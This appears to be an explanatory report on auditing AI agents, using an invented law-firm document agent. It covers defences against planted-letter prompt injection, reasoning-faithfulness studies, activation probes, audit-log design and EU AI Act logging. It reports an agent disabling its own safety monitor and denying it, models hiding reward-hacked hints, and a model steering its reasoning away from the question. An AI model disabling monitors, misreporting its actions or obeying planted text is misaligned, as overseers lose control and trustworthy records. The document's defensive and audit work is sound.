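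Wang tested the design on 24 scenarios, each replayed in four kinds of agent software. The design produced the expected response, such as allowing an action or asking for approval, in all 96 cases, compared with 58.3% for a set of fixed rules. Wang warns that a perfect score doesn't mean the problem is solved. Outsiders can't repeat the test because Wang hasn't published the scenarios or the exact thresholds. The word "proof" also slightly overstates what a certificate provides, which is evidence of how a system handled an action. The action may still have been a mistake.

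CaMeL comes closest to making the plan binding. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* describes CaMeL as separating control flow (the order and conditions of the steps) from untrusted data. The steps are written as a program before the agent reads any untrusted text. A custom interpreter runs the program and uses "capabilities", labels on data that limit what the program may do with it. A related system, IPIGuard, has the agent plan a graph of tool calls, then restricts the agent to that graph.

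The planted letter could then still affect the summary, but it could not add a second email. If the program took an address from the letter, a suitable label could stop the program from using it as a recipient. Planted text might still influence a choice the program leaves to the model. In the earlier Python version of the plan, for instance, it might lead the model to answer "No" when asked whether the summary reveals strategy. The program would then follow a path its author had allowed, and the lawyer's approval would be the only remaining check.

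| Mechanism | What it guarantees, if it works as designed | What it cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | A call that passes through it and violates a written policy does not run | Whether an ordinary-looking call belongs to the approved plan |
| P-7 grant, checked at the gateway | The approved file goes to the approved address | Whether the person understood the file, or should have approved it |
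| RunAgent | The steps run under the plan's control structure, with checks until the retries run out | Constraints that the model failed to derive |
| Action certificate | A record shows how the system handled the action and whether approval could have stopped it | Whether the decision was right |
| CaMeL | Text in a file cannot add steps to the program | Whether the program does what the user meant, or whether the summary is accurate |

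With these mechanisms, the firm still has to decide what happens when a plan has to change. If the software stops at every surprise, the lawyer will often come back to an unfinished task, but the original approval means very little if the agent can revise its plan freely. A reasonable rule would let the agent change steps that stay inside the matter folder, such as running text recognition on scanned pages, but require a new grant for any new recipient, attachment or outside service. After the bounced email, the agent could prepare a message to the private address but would have to leave it in the drafts folder for the lawyer to see.

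## Whether the agent's written reasoning explains its actions

Suppose the document agent writes a message to the private address, leaves it in the drafts folder, and adds the note "The office mailbox is full, and this address is on outside counsel's letterhead." The lawyer can check both facts but will find it much harder to tell whether they are why the agent chose the address. The agent could have written the same note if it had been following an instruction planted in one of the letters.

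### What the agent did, and why

Anyone with a log of an agent's actions can check whether it followed its plan, but the log can't confirm the agent's stated reasons for those actions. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer or action. Reasoning can be sensible and factually accurate but still unfaithful.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness to see whether agents gather the evidence they need before they act. It does not establish whether the model internally relied on that evidence. For example, the document agent's log might show that it opened the letter with the right address, but not that the letter influenced its choice. Some agents acted even when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence.

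Comparing reasoning with actions can still expose contradictions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for runs in which a model mentions a risk in its reasoning and then makes a forbidden tool call. If the document agent wrote "this file is privileged" and then emailed the file to a stranger, a reviewer would have good reason to investigate, although the text wouldn't explain why the agent went ahead. The method searches for set phrases and works only where the model's reasoning is available.

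An agent may also describe its actions afterwards, and records can prove that description wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had removed a program's connection to a safety monitor while moving the program to a new setup. The agent then denied this to the user, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Anyone who could compare the program before and after the move could see that the denial was false. OpenAI found that the agent had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, but the company had no "satisfying explanation" for the behavior.

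### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithful reasoning gives a model a reason for its answer that the researchers already know about, then checks whether the model mentions it:

1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that an expert favors B.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
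4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Over 41,832 runs, the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

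How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. When it was the user's own opinion, they acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. This is a concern for delegated work because, if the lawyer mentions in passing that a claim looks weak, the agent's summary may favor that view while its reasoning cites only the documents.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Young cites a comparison in which three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The higher rates in the newer test are therefore weak evidence that models have improved.

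Chance can also distort the count, because a model that answers the same question many times won't always choose the same option. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, correct for this. Let p₁ be the share of runs in which the model chooses the hinted option when it sees the hint, and p₀ the share when it doesn't. If the hint makes that option more common, it must have influenced at least this share of the hinted answers:

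R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Let *a* be the share of the hinted answers whose reasoning uses the hint. The score, which can't exceed 1, is:

M = a / R

Suppose a model answers one question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. It chooses B 60 times with the hint and 20 times without. About 20 of the 60 answers might have been B anyway, so the hint influenced at least 40. R is therefore 40/60, or about 0.67. If the reasoning uses the hint in 15 of the 60 cases, *a* is 0.25 and M is about 0.38. In at least 25 of the 60 cases, the hint influenced the answer but the reasoning didn't show it.

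The calculation can't identify those 25 cases. Bürger and colleagues make claims only about groups of runs, so even a thorough test of a model wouldn't establish whether its reasoning about a particular email was faithful. A model could also get a perfect score simply by naming every detail in the question as a reason.

### Changing or cutting the reasoning

Researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step, for example by replacing a 2 with a 7, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

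Here are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, on three sets of questions:

| Questions | Correct before any edit | Followed the error to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and specialist knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that written steps are largely decorative on easy tasks and affect the answer more as tasks get harder. Further tests showed that difficulty mattered much more than the type of edit. "Decorative" may be a little strong, because the steps before the edit were still intact and the model could have redone the calculation from them. A step that affects the answer can also leave out the main reason for that answer, and Jia and Mu don't claim their test measures whether the text describes the model's internal computation.

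*Project Ariadne* (2026) applies a similar test to agents. In one case, the researchers forced an agent to start from the premise that humans aren't changing the climate, and its final answer was almost identical to the original. *Project Ariadne* takes this as a sign that the agent's reasoning was a justification for an answer it would have given anyway. That is plausible, but a good agent should also reject a false premise, so the result doesn't show whether its ordinary reasoning is faithful.

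A third method cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer immediately. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. They also trained probes (small classifiers) to predict the final answer from the model's activations, and used another language model to check whether the text of the unfinished reasoning had reached an answer.

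On general-knowledge questions, the probes and the forced answers often matched the final answer near the start, well before the reader could tell what it would be. The models had in effect settled on an answer but kept writing as if they were still deciding. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was more genuine. All three methods started near chance and improved at about the same rate as the text went on. The contrast between the two sets of questions was smaller for GPT-OSS. Some of the hesitation was also genuine, since backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large shift.

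### When the model needs to write

These results fit an argument that Emmons and colleagues made in 2025. They pointed out that earlier tests had found unfaithful reasoning on questions that models could answer without reasoning. They argued that the written steps should be much more useful to someone monitoring a model when the model needs them to succeed.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) offers some theoretical support. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next piece of text. If a task has many steps that each depend on the last, the model has to write down intermediate results. The paper proves that on the most strictly sequential tasks, a model's accuracy depends entirely on the content of its written reasoning, however its developers trained it.

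But even when a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it. Bürger and colleagues asked models to diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records, and counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labeled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either detail.

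The model may have done the hard part in writing and considered these details separately at the end. To test this, the researchers took reasoning the model had written without one of the details and added that detail just as the model settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the usual effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. The details therefore seem to have influenced the diagnosis mostly by changing the written reasoning, even though it didn't mention them. Bürger and colleagues suggest that reasoning will reveal an influence if the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on it.

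The experiments used fairly small models and harmless tasks, but the finding is relevant to agents. An agent may need pages of reasoning to summarize a complicated dispute, but it needs hardly any to choose between two addresses. Its reasoning may therefore be least informative about the choice the lawyer most wants explained.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, can complete a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning than earlier models. It cites UK AI Security Institute tests suggesting that the tasks Astra can do this way may be about ten times as long as those earlier models could do.

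### How training changes what reasoning reveals

OpenAI measured how much Astra's reasoning reveals by having another model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra had done. The monitor was given the reasoning, the actions or the whole run. It did substantially better when it could read the reasoning than when it had only the actions, so written reasoning is still useful even though it is sometimes unfaithful.

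However, Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. Longer reasoning closed most of the gap. In a test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that opinion. Astra's actions and final answers were more informative than its predecessor's, though.

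Astra is also better at controlling its reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI gave models instructions such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of words) long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, which was about a historical official. Astra's reasoning described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, and it then answered correctly.

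This control increased during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and OpenAI is still investigating why. Rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself could teach a model to write what its developers want to read, but OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't do this to any significant extent. It also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text; the question about the official required only recall.

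Rewarding results can also teach a model to use a shortcut without mentioning it. Young reports that in the 2025 experiments by Anthropic researchers, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward but mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Changing the reward used in training can make a model's written reasoning more revealing. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which models rewarded only for results justify a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, while a model trained with a different reward does mention it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method works.

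Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. They used probes to detect how three small models reached their answers, then compared the probes' findings with the written reasoning. On questions with a misleading hint, Llama 3.1's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 28.6% of the cases where the probe detected its influence, and Gemma 2's did in 23.1%. Across three kinds of task, agreement between the probes and the written reasoning ranged from 0.448 to 0.759, where 1 is perfect agreement.

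The researchers then trained the models with a reward for agreement. With the best method for each model and task, the scores rose by an average of 25.5%. On the hint questions, the models learned to report influences they had previously left out. On multiplication problems, they changed how they calculated, so that the answer came from the steps they wrote. However, the probes were only 83% to 91% accurate, so the training sometimes rewarded a model for matching a mistaken reading of it.

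### Full, summarized and hidden reasoning

A reviewer can use these tests only if they can see the reasoning. People who run an open-weight model receive every word it writes, which is how Young could examine 12 such models. Providers of the leading closed models have mostly stopped showing the raw reasoning.

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the raw reasoning. Anthropic displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning in early 2025, but its developer interface returned summaries for the later Claude 4 models. Google also replaced raw reasoning with summaries in its developer tools that spring. Some products, such as Claude Code and the developer version of Google's research agent, don't even show a summary by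 default.

One commercial reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's output. Step-by-step reasoning is much better training material than bare answers. DeepSeek demonstrated this by training a family of much smaller reasoning models on the output of its own R1.

OpenAI's argument for hiding the raw reasoning so that it can monitor it has some merit. If customers could read the raw reasoning, a company would have an incentive to train the model to make it look presentable, and the text might then reveal less. But this justifies hiding the reasoning from ordinary users more than from an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential.

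Reviewers have much weaker evidence when a model's reasoning is hidden. In Young's tests, a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but final answers are also shorter and have less room for it.

If a reviewer sees only a summary of the model's reasoning and it doesn't mention the planted letter, the reviewer can't tell whether the model or the summarizer left it out. The reviewer also can't edit one step of the original reasoning and have the model continue from there.

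OpenAI, the provider, has neither problem. It monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers with a system that reads the reasoning as well as the actions. The law firm would have the agent's tool calls and perhaps a summary, so it couldn't repeat OpenAI's check.

### Reading activations before a tool call

Activations are another source of evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used them to study tool calls in GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Their software reads the model's activations just before each step and breaks them into features, some of which people can label. One probe then predicts whether the step requires a tool, and another predicts whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk.

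The first probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, and about half of the steps tested required a tool. It was most useful for detecting necessary calls that the agent failed to make. In a replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS missed 343 such calls, and the probe flagged about 258 of them. An ordinary log has no entry for a call the agent never made, so a reviewer could easily overlook the omission.

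The second probe was 90.3% accurate for GPT-OSS, only slightly better than guessing "low" every time. That would have been right 88.8% of the time, because 876 of the 987 tool calls in that test were low risk. The probe did identify 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, all of which constant guessing would have missed. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels with keywords, and the high-risk group included logins and outgoing messages. Such a probe might warn that the document agent was about to send an email. The harness can already detect the email from the tool call and hold it at an approval gate, and the probe wouldn't show whether the recipient was the right lawyer.

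The labeled features give a reviewer something to examine. Several of the strongest risk features in Gemma concerned passwords and logins, which are plausible signs of risk. One of the strongest in GPT-OSS was labeled "motivation / overcoming challenges", which has no obvious connection to risk. Probes that used the raw activations predicted better on the main test data, but they don't provide labels to examine.

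None of this establishes why an agent acted. When Tatsat and Shater removed the ten strongest features for GPT-OSS, the first probe's prediction changed in 4 of 10 cases. This shows the probe depended on those features, but they didn't test whether the model's own decision did. They leave that to future experiments that would change the features while the model is choosing its action.

Examining a single decision may also miss the cause of a failure. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that explaining each component separately can't fully account for an agent's failures, because each result changes what the model sees next. If the document agent misreads a scanned letter at step 2 and so emails the wrong person at step 4, the activations just before the email may show nothing unusual.

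Users of closed models can't run these probes because the weights and activations stay on the provider's servers. Only the provider, or an auditor to whom it gives white-box access, can inspect them. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating as Astra's reasoning becomes less informative. A law firm that wanted to run the probes itself would have to run its agent on an open-weight model.

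## What a record of each step has to contain

Suppose a client asks the law firm, six months after a run, whether the document agent sent the client's papers to anyone who shouldn't have them. An auditor would need a record of what the agent did, because neither its written reasoning nor its activations would answer the question. What the auditor can conclude depends on which fields the record holds for each step.

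### Five parts of an audit verdict

A useful answer to the client might read: "On March 4, the agent emailed the summary to outside counsel. This was its first attempt, and a lawyer had already approved the email. The email complied with version 3 of policy P-7. A user named Alvarez gave the agent the task, and the agent used the firm's email tool. The log carries a valid signature." Nian and colleagues write such a verdict as five parts:

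V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here *s* is the action, *c* is its context, ν is "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, *r* is whoever was responsible, and σ is the protection against later changes to the record. Each part answers a different question and needs different fields:

| Part | Property the record needs | Auditor's question | Fields for an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | What happened? | Tool, recipient, attachment hash, mail server's reply |
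| c | Lifecycle coverage | What led up to it? | Earlier attempts, refusals, approvals |
| ν | Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Policy version and every value the policy depends on |
| r | Responsibility attribution | Who was behind it? | User, agents, tool and outside service, in order |
| σ | Evidence integrity | Could someone have changed the record? | Hash chain or signature |

A record can do well on one part and fail on another. For example, a log may describe every email perfectly but sit in a database that any administrator can edit. Nian and colleagues grade integrity as no protection (0), a log that only accepts new entries (1), entries linked by hashes (2), or signed entries (3). Even a log with a high grade may contain entries that were false when the harness wrote them.

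They argue that all five parts are necessary, since removing any one leaves a verdict that is incomplete or that nobody can trust. They haven't proved that five are enough, and expect agents controlling physical machines might need more.

In the invented law-firm case, Zhao and colleagues give the agent's log entry for the approved email roughly these fields:

```
id:          tx-19
time:        2026-03-04 10:02:14 UTC
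agent:       doc-agent 2.4.1
user:        alvarez
tool:        send_email
recipient:   [full address of outside counsel]
attachment:  hash 9f2c...
grant:       g-5531
```

This is a good entry. The recipient and the hash identify what was sent and to whom, the grant points to the approval, and the identifier lets an auditor find the same email in other systems' logs. The entry still lacks the mail server's reply, the model version, and a record of whether the agent had tried before.

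### Scoring the record of a ten-action run

Nian and colleagues also propose measures for each part. Four of them cover most of what a firm would want to know about its log:

- Action coverage = relevant actions that appear in the record ÷ all relevant actions.
- Record fidelity = the average, over the recorded actions, of (needed fields in the record ÷ needed fields).
- Lifecycle coverage = phases of the run that the record shows ÷ all phases that occurred.
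- Policy decidability = rules that the record can settle ÷ all rules.

"Relevant" actions are those a policy might concern, including approvals and handovers to other agents. The needed fields are the smallest set from which someone could reconstruct an action's effect.

Take an invented run of the document agent with ten relevant actions and a fairly ordinary log:

| | Action | Needed fields | In the log |
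|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files in the matter folder | Folder, file list | Both |
| 2 | Read the complaint | Path, hash | Path |
| 3 | Read the contract | Path, hash | Path |
| 4 | Read a letter | Path, hash | Path |
| 5 | Write the summary | Path, hash | Path |
| 6 | Try to email the summary; the harness refuses, as nobody has approved it | Recipient, attachment hash, reason | No entry |
| 7 | The lawyer approves the email | Person, recipient, attachment hash | No entry |
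| 8 | Email the summary to outside counsel; it bounces | Account, recipient, attachment hash, server's reply | All but the hash |
| 9 | Ask the firm's contacts agent for another address | Receiving agent, message | Receiving agent |
| 10 | Email the summary to the new address | Account, recipient, attachment hash, server's reply | All but the hash |

Eight of the ten actions have an entry, so action coverage is 0.8. For record fidelity, action 1 scores 1, actions 2 to 5 and action 9 score 0.5 each, and the two emails score 0.75 each. The total is 5, and dividing by the eight recorded actions gives 0.625.

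The run has seven phases: reading, writing, the refused attempt, the approval, sending, the handover and sending again. The log records five of them, so lifecycle coverage is 5/7, or about 0.71. Nian and colleagues pair this with a "gap burden", the total size of the missing phases, which is two steps here. This is sensible because a missing phase could be a single click or a thousand tool calls.

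Policy decidability depends on the firm's rules. Suppose there are five:

| Rule | Needed fields | Can the log settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads only files in the matter folder | Path | Yes |
| Emails go only to addresses at outside counsel's firm | Recipient | Yes |
| No email goes to the opposing side | Recipient | Yes |
| A person approves each outside email, including its recipient, before the agent sends it | Approval, recipient | No |
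| The attachment is the file that the person approved | Approval, attachment hash | No |

An auditor can answer three of the five questions from the log, so the score is 0.6. The auditor can't tell from it whether anyone approved sending the summary to the second address, which is the most worrying question about this run.

A firm can calculate action coverage for a scripted test run, where it knows what really happened, but not from the log alone. Policy decidability counts every rule equally, although a law firm probably cares more about rules on approvals than rules on folders. It also covers only rules that software can check, which excludes a rule such as "the summary must not reveal our strategy" because no choice of fields would let software settle it by simple comparison. Nian and colleagues leave each organization to decide what scores are good enough, without guidance on how.

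### When the recipient is missing

Suppose a developer removes the recipient field from the log, perhaps to protect people's privacy. Action coverage stays at 0.8 because every email still has an entry. Record fidelity falls slightly, from 0.625 to about 0.56, because each email's entry now has only two of the four fields it needs. But policy decidability drops from 0.6 to 0.2. Auditors can no longer use the log to check either rule about where emails may go, which leaves only the rule about the folder.

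A longer log wouldn't help. Nian and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let R be all the fields that the record contains about the steps that bear on the rule. The record can settle the rule only if F is a subset of R:

F ⊆ R

If the recipient belongs to F but appears nowhere in R, the condition fails. The condition doesn't depend on the number of entries, so the rule remains undecidable even with a million logged emails if the log omits their recipients. The researchers admit that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definition of a required field. It is still useful because buyers of logging software may take a large volume of logs as a sign of a thorough record.

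R includes everything that any entry reveals about a step. If the mail server's reply contained the recipient's address, or if the auditor also had the mail gateway's log, the rule would become decidable again. Without such a source, the right verdict is "undecidable" rather than "violation", since both emails may have gone to outside counsel's firm.

The proof also suggests how to design a log. The firm can first write down its rules, then list the fields each rule requires and check that the log has a place for all of them. This takes an afternoon and has to happen before the run.

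### What ordinary traces leave out

Developers mostly use traces to find bugs and slow steps. According to Nian and colleagues, these traces often omit or poorly represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers between agents.

The record has to include failed attempts because they can change how an auditor interprets later actions. In the ten-action run, an auditor who saw only action 10 would find an ordinary email to an unfamiliar address. If the record also included the bounce, the email would look like an attempt to get around a full mailbox. The record needs the refused attempt in action 6 for the same reason.

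If the log has no approval for an email, the lawyer may not have given one, or the software may not have recorded it. One possible remedy is to write an entry whenever a phase begins and ends, even if only to note that the rules required no approval. Nian and colleagues treat the problem as unsolved. However, Aegis, the interception tool, records allowed, blocked, waiting and approved calls as separate states.

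Handovers between agents break the chain of responsibility. If the contacts agent in action 9 took the new address from an outside directory, the document agent's log might show the email tool and the document agent but not the directory. Nian and colleagues measure the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain, from the tool back to the person who started the task. When several agents contribute to one outcome, the auditor needs a graph of who influenced whom. This is harder to record because a trace usually shows what each step did but not which earlier results it relied on.

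The record has to include versions, which are easy to forget because they rarely change during a run. To test whether the agent would make the same mistake again, an auditor needs to know which model it used. The tool's version matters too, because two identical calls to an email tool would have different effects if an update between them made the tool copy every message to an archive. Zhao and colleagues therefore want the run record to identify the model, the tool schemas and each control, such as the approval gate and the policy. They note that a July 2026 draft on AI documentation from NIST, the US standards agency, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems for later.

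It is hard to tell how common these gaps are. Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects with their own scanner and reported 617 security findings, about 64% of which involved tools that accept unchecked input from a model. Because these are security problems, they are only indirect evidence about logs. Their review of earlier research is more relevant. None of the work they compared covered all five parts of a verdict, and context and integrity were the most neglected.

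### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Shared formats could fix some of this. Many companies trace their software using formats from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Each operation is recorded as a "span" with a name, start and end times, and other attributes. The spans from one task form a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. For the document agent, one span would cover the whole task, with spans beneath it for each model call and tool call.

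An auditor who knows these names can read traces from different products without learning a new format each time. The conventions have expanded quickly. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, and 1.41 added workflows and required the name of a tool's span to include the tool's name. The conventions for the Model Context Protocol include a way to pass a trace's identity between the agent and an outside tool, according to the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry. If both sides use it, this could connect the agent's handover to what happened in the tool.

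A developer can follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, which were still in development in May 2026, and easily end up without the most important fields. Under these conventions, existing tracing software should keep using version 1.36 or earlier by default, so that an update doesn't break customers' systems. A firm could therefore install current software and get traces in a format that predates the tool-call details. In the newer versions, the arguments and results of tool calls are opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. With the defaults, a trace could show that `send_email` ran for 0.8 seconds but not who received the email.

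None of the span types listed above represents an approval or a refusal either. A developer can add attributes to record approvals and refusals, but other companies' software won't necessarily recognize them.

Two IETF proposals aim to add the links that traces lack. A draft architecture for auditing agents' delegations would have every participant write its own audit records and pass a shared context along with each request. Outside parties could also keep logs. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* proposes common data models that would connect a user's intent, the chain of delegation, the permissions at the time and the resulting action. If these proposals succeed, the firm could trace an email back through another company's agent. Both are at an early stage, and recording intent will be difficult. A log can store the request "send it to outside counsel", but that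 doesn't show which of two lawyers the user meant.

### The EU AI Act

The most important legal requirement is Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. For most systems, the article doesn't specify what data to record, as the appliedAI Institute, which publishes guidance on the Act, points out.

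The only list in Article 12 applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. It includes the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. Most of this would be useless for an agent that sends emails, but companies can easily mistake the list for a general standard. *Record-Keeping*, BAUER GROUP's unfinished compliance notes, presents similar items as minimum requirements without mentioning that the list is limited to remote biometric identification.

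Three other articles matter here:

- Article 14 concerns human oversight. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limitations and remain aware of automation bias. A log of approvals doesn't show either, as Zhao and colleagues point out.
- Article 19 concerns providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control".
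- Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organizations that use a system.

The law firm would be a deployer if it bought its agent, and probably also a provider if it built a high-risk one. The phrase about control could leave a gap when an agent uses outside services, since the firm isn't required to keep logs it never receives.

The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that summarizes files for a private law firm would probably not count as high-risk, so the firm may never have to meet these duties. Its clients and insurers might still ask for similar records.

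### Technical standards and guidance

Technical standards may specify the details. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached the final-draft stage in August 2026. A European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was under approval in late September. Zhao and colleagues couldn't read either draft when they wrote their paper that month, so they couldn't tell whether the drafts list the fields needed to settle a particular claim.

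The IETF's July 2026 draft on agent authorization is public and more specific. Kasselman and colleagues require audit events to include at least:

- the agent's authenticated identity
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the authorization decision
- the time and an identifier that connects records of the same request
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
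- any later withdrawal of permission, and its cause

This list covers responsibility and permissions well, but it doesn't require the arguments that determine an action's effect. Zhao and colleagues found the same gap in the version that replaced the draft in September. An entry could state that the document agent, acting for Alvarez, had permission to send an email at 10:02, and fill every field on the list without naming the recipient. An auditor then couldn't tell from the record whether the agent had followed any rule about recipients. The list is only a minimum, and the draft's broader goal is that auditors can reconstruct what an agent did, so a careful developer would add the arguments anyway, but it would be better to require them. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, already recommends logging them.

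Experts from several governments, companies and universities met in Singapore in May 2026 and produced the fullest list of what to record. Under their principle of auditability, authorized people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. They advise developers to record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Users should be able to inspect what the agent did for them. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping their records consistent.

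It is also useful to record rejected plans, which could show that the agent had considered the private address before the first email bounced. The agent's reasoning may be unfaithful, so an auditor should use it for leads and rely on the tool calls and results for what happened.

### Recovering who wrote what

Sometimes only the agents' final text survives. A lawyer might copy a report by several agents into an email, and the harness might delete its logs a month later. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a method called implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signal in the text itself:

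1. Each agent gets its own secret key, and a trusted auditor gets a register of all the keys.
2. While an agent writes, software uses its key to change the probabilities of the next token slightly. In tests on arithmetic and school mathematics, this didn't significantly affect accuracy.
3. The auditor later moves a window along the finished text and measures how well each stretch matches each key.
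4. Software finds the points where the best-matching key changes, and assigns each segment to an agent.

For a window of *w* tokens that starts at position *t*, the score of agent *a* is the average match between the tokens and that agent's key:

f(t, a) = (1/w) · Σ x_j(a), for j from t to t + w − 1

In texts written by four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models given only the text assigned less than a third correctly.

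A harder test used transcripts of runs that had failed. The task was to name the agent at fault and the step at which the run went wrong. The researchers tried three ways of finding the fault, so each result is a range:

| | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, with the signal | 33–54% | 10–24% |
| No agent names, without the signal | 0–4% | 3–10% |
| No agent names, with the signal | 21.5–24.5% | 4–15% |

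When the names were removed, the signal helped a lot in finding the agent at fault, but the answer was still wrong at least three-quarters of the time. The signal helped very little in finding the faulty step. This is partly because finding faults is hard even with a full transcript, where the best method identified the right agent only about half the time.

The method also has to be in place before anything goes wrong, and every agent has to cooperate. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers didn't test it against someone trying to remove or forge it. Because the method changes token probabilities, a firm that uses a closed model would generally need the provider's help.

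Even a perfect version would only establish which agent wrote which part of a text. If the firm's client wants to know who received the summary, the text won't contain the answer, so the firm should check the mail gateway's log before trying any statistical method.

### Privacy, retention and storage

The fullest record would contain everything the agent read and wrote. For a law firm, that means a second archive of its clients' secrets, which attackers could steal and more of the firm's staff might be able to open. EU data protection law also requires organizations to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suggest redaction, encryption and limited access, but they haven't shown which would keep a record detailed enough for an audit.

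Hashes solve part of the problem. If the log holds only a hash of the summary, an auditor who later obtains the file can confirm that it is the one the agent sent, but someone who steals the log can't read the summary. Kasselman and colleagues give similar advice about access tokens, which let an agent use a service. They recommend logging only a token's identifier or hash, because a thief could use the token itself.

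Hashing has drawbacks too. If the firm has deleted the summary, its hash won't show what the summary contained. Hashing an email address gives weak protection, because an attacker can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. A hash that also depends on a secret key is safer, but then the auditor needs the key or the help of someone who has it. Storing recipients' addresses and restricting who can read the log is probably simpler.

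The retention period is also a compromise. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a law firm, since a client might discover years later that a document was leaked. But keeping everything for years would be hard to justify, particularly the full text of files the agent opened and didn't use.

Storage costs depend heavily on how the harness writes the log. Since every request to the model repeats the whole conversation, a log that saves each one in full grows quickly. For a run of *n* steps that each add *k* tokens, it will contain:

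k · n(n + 1) / 2 tokens

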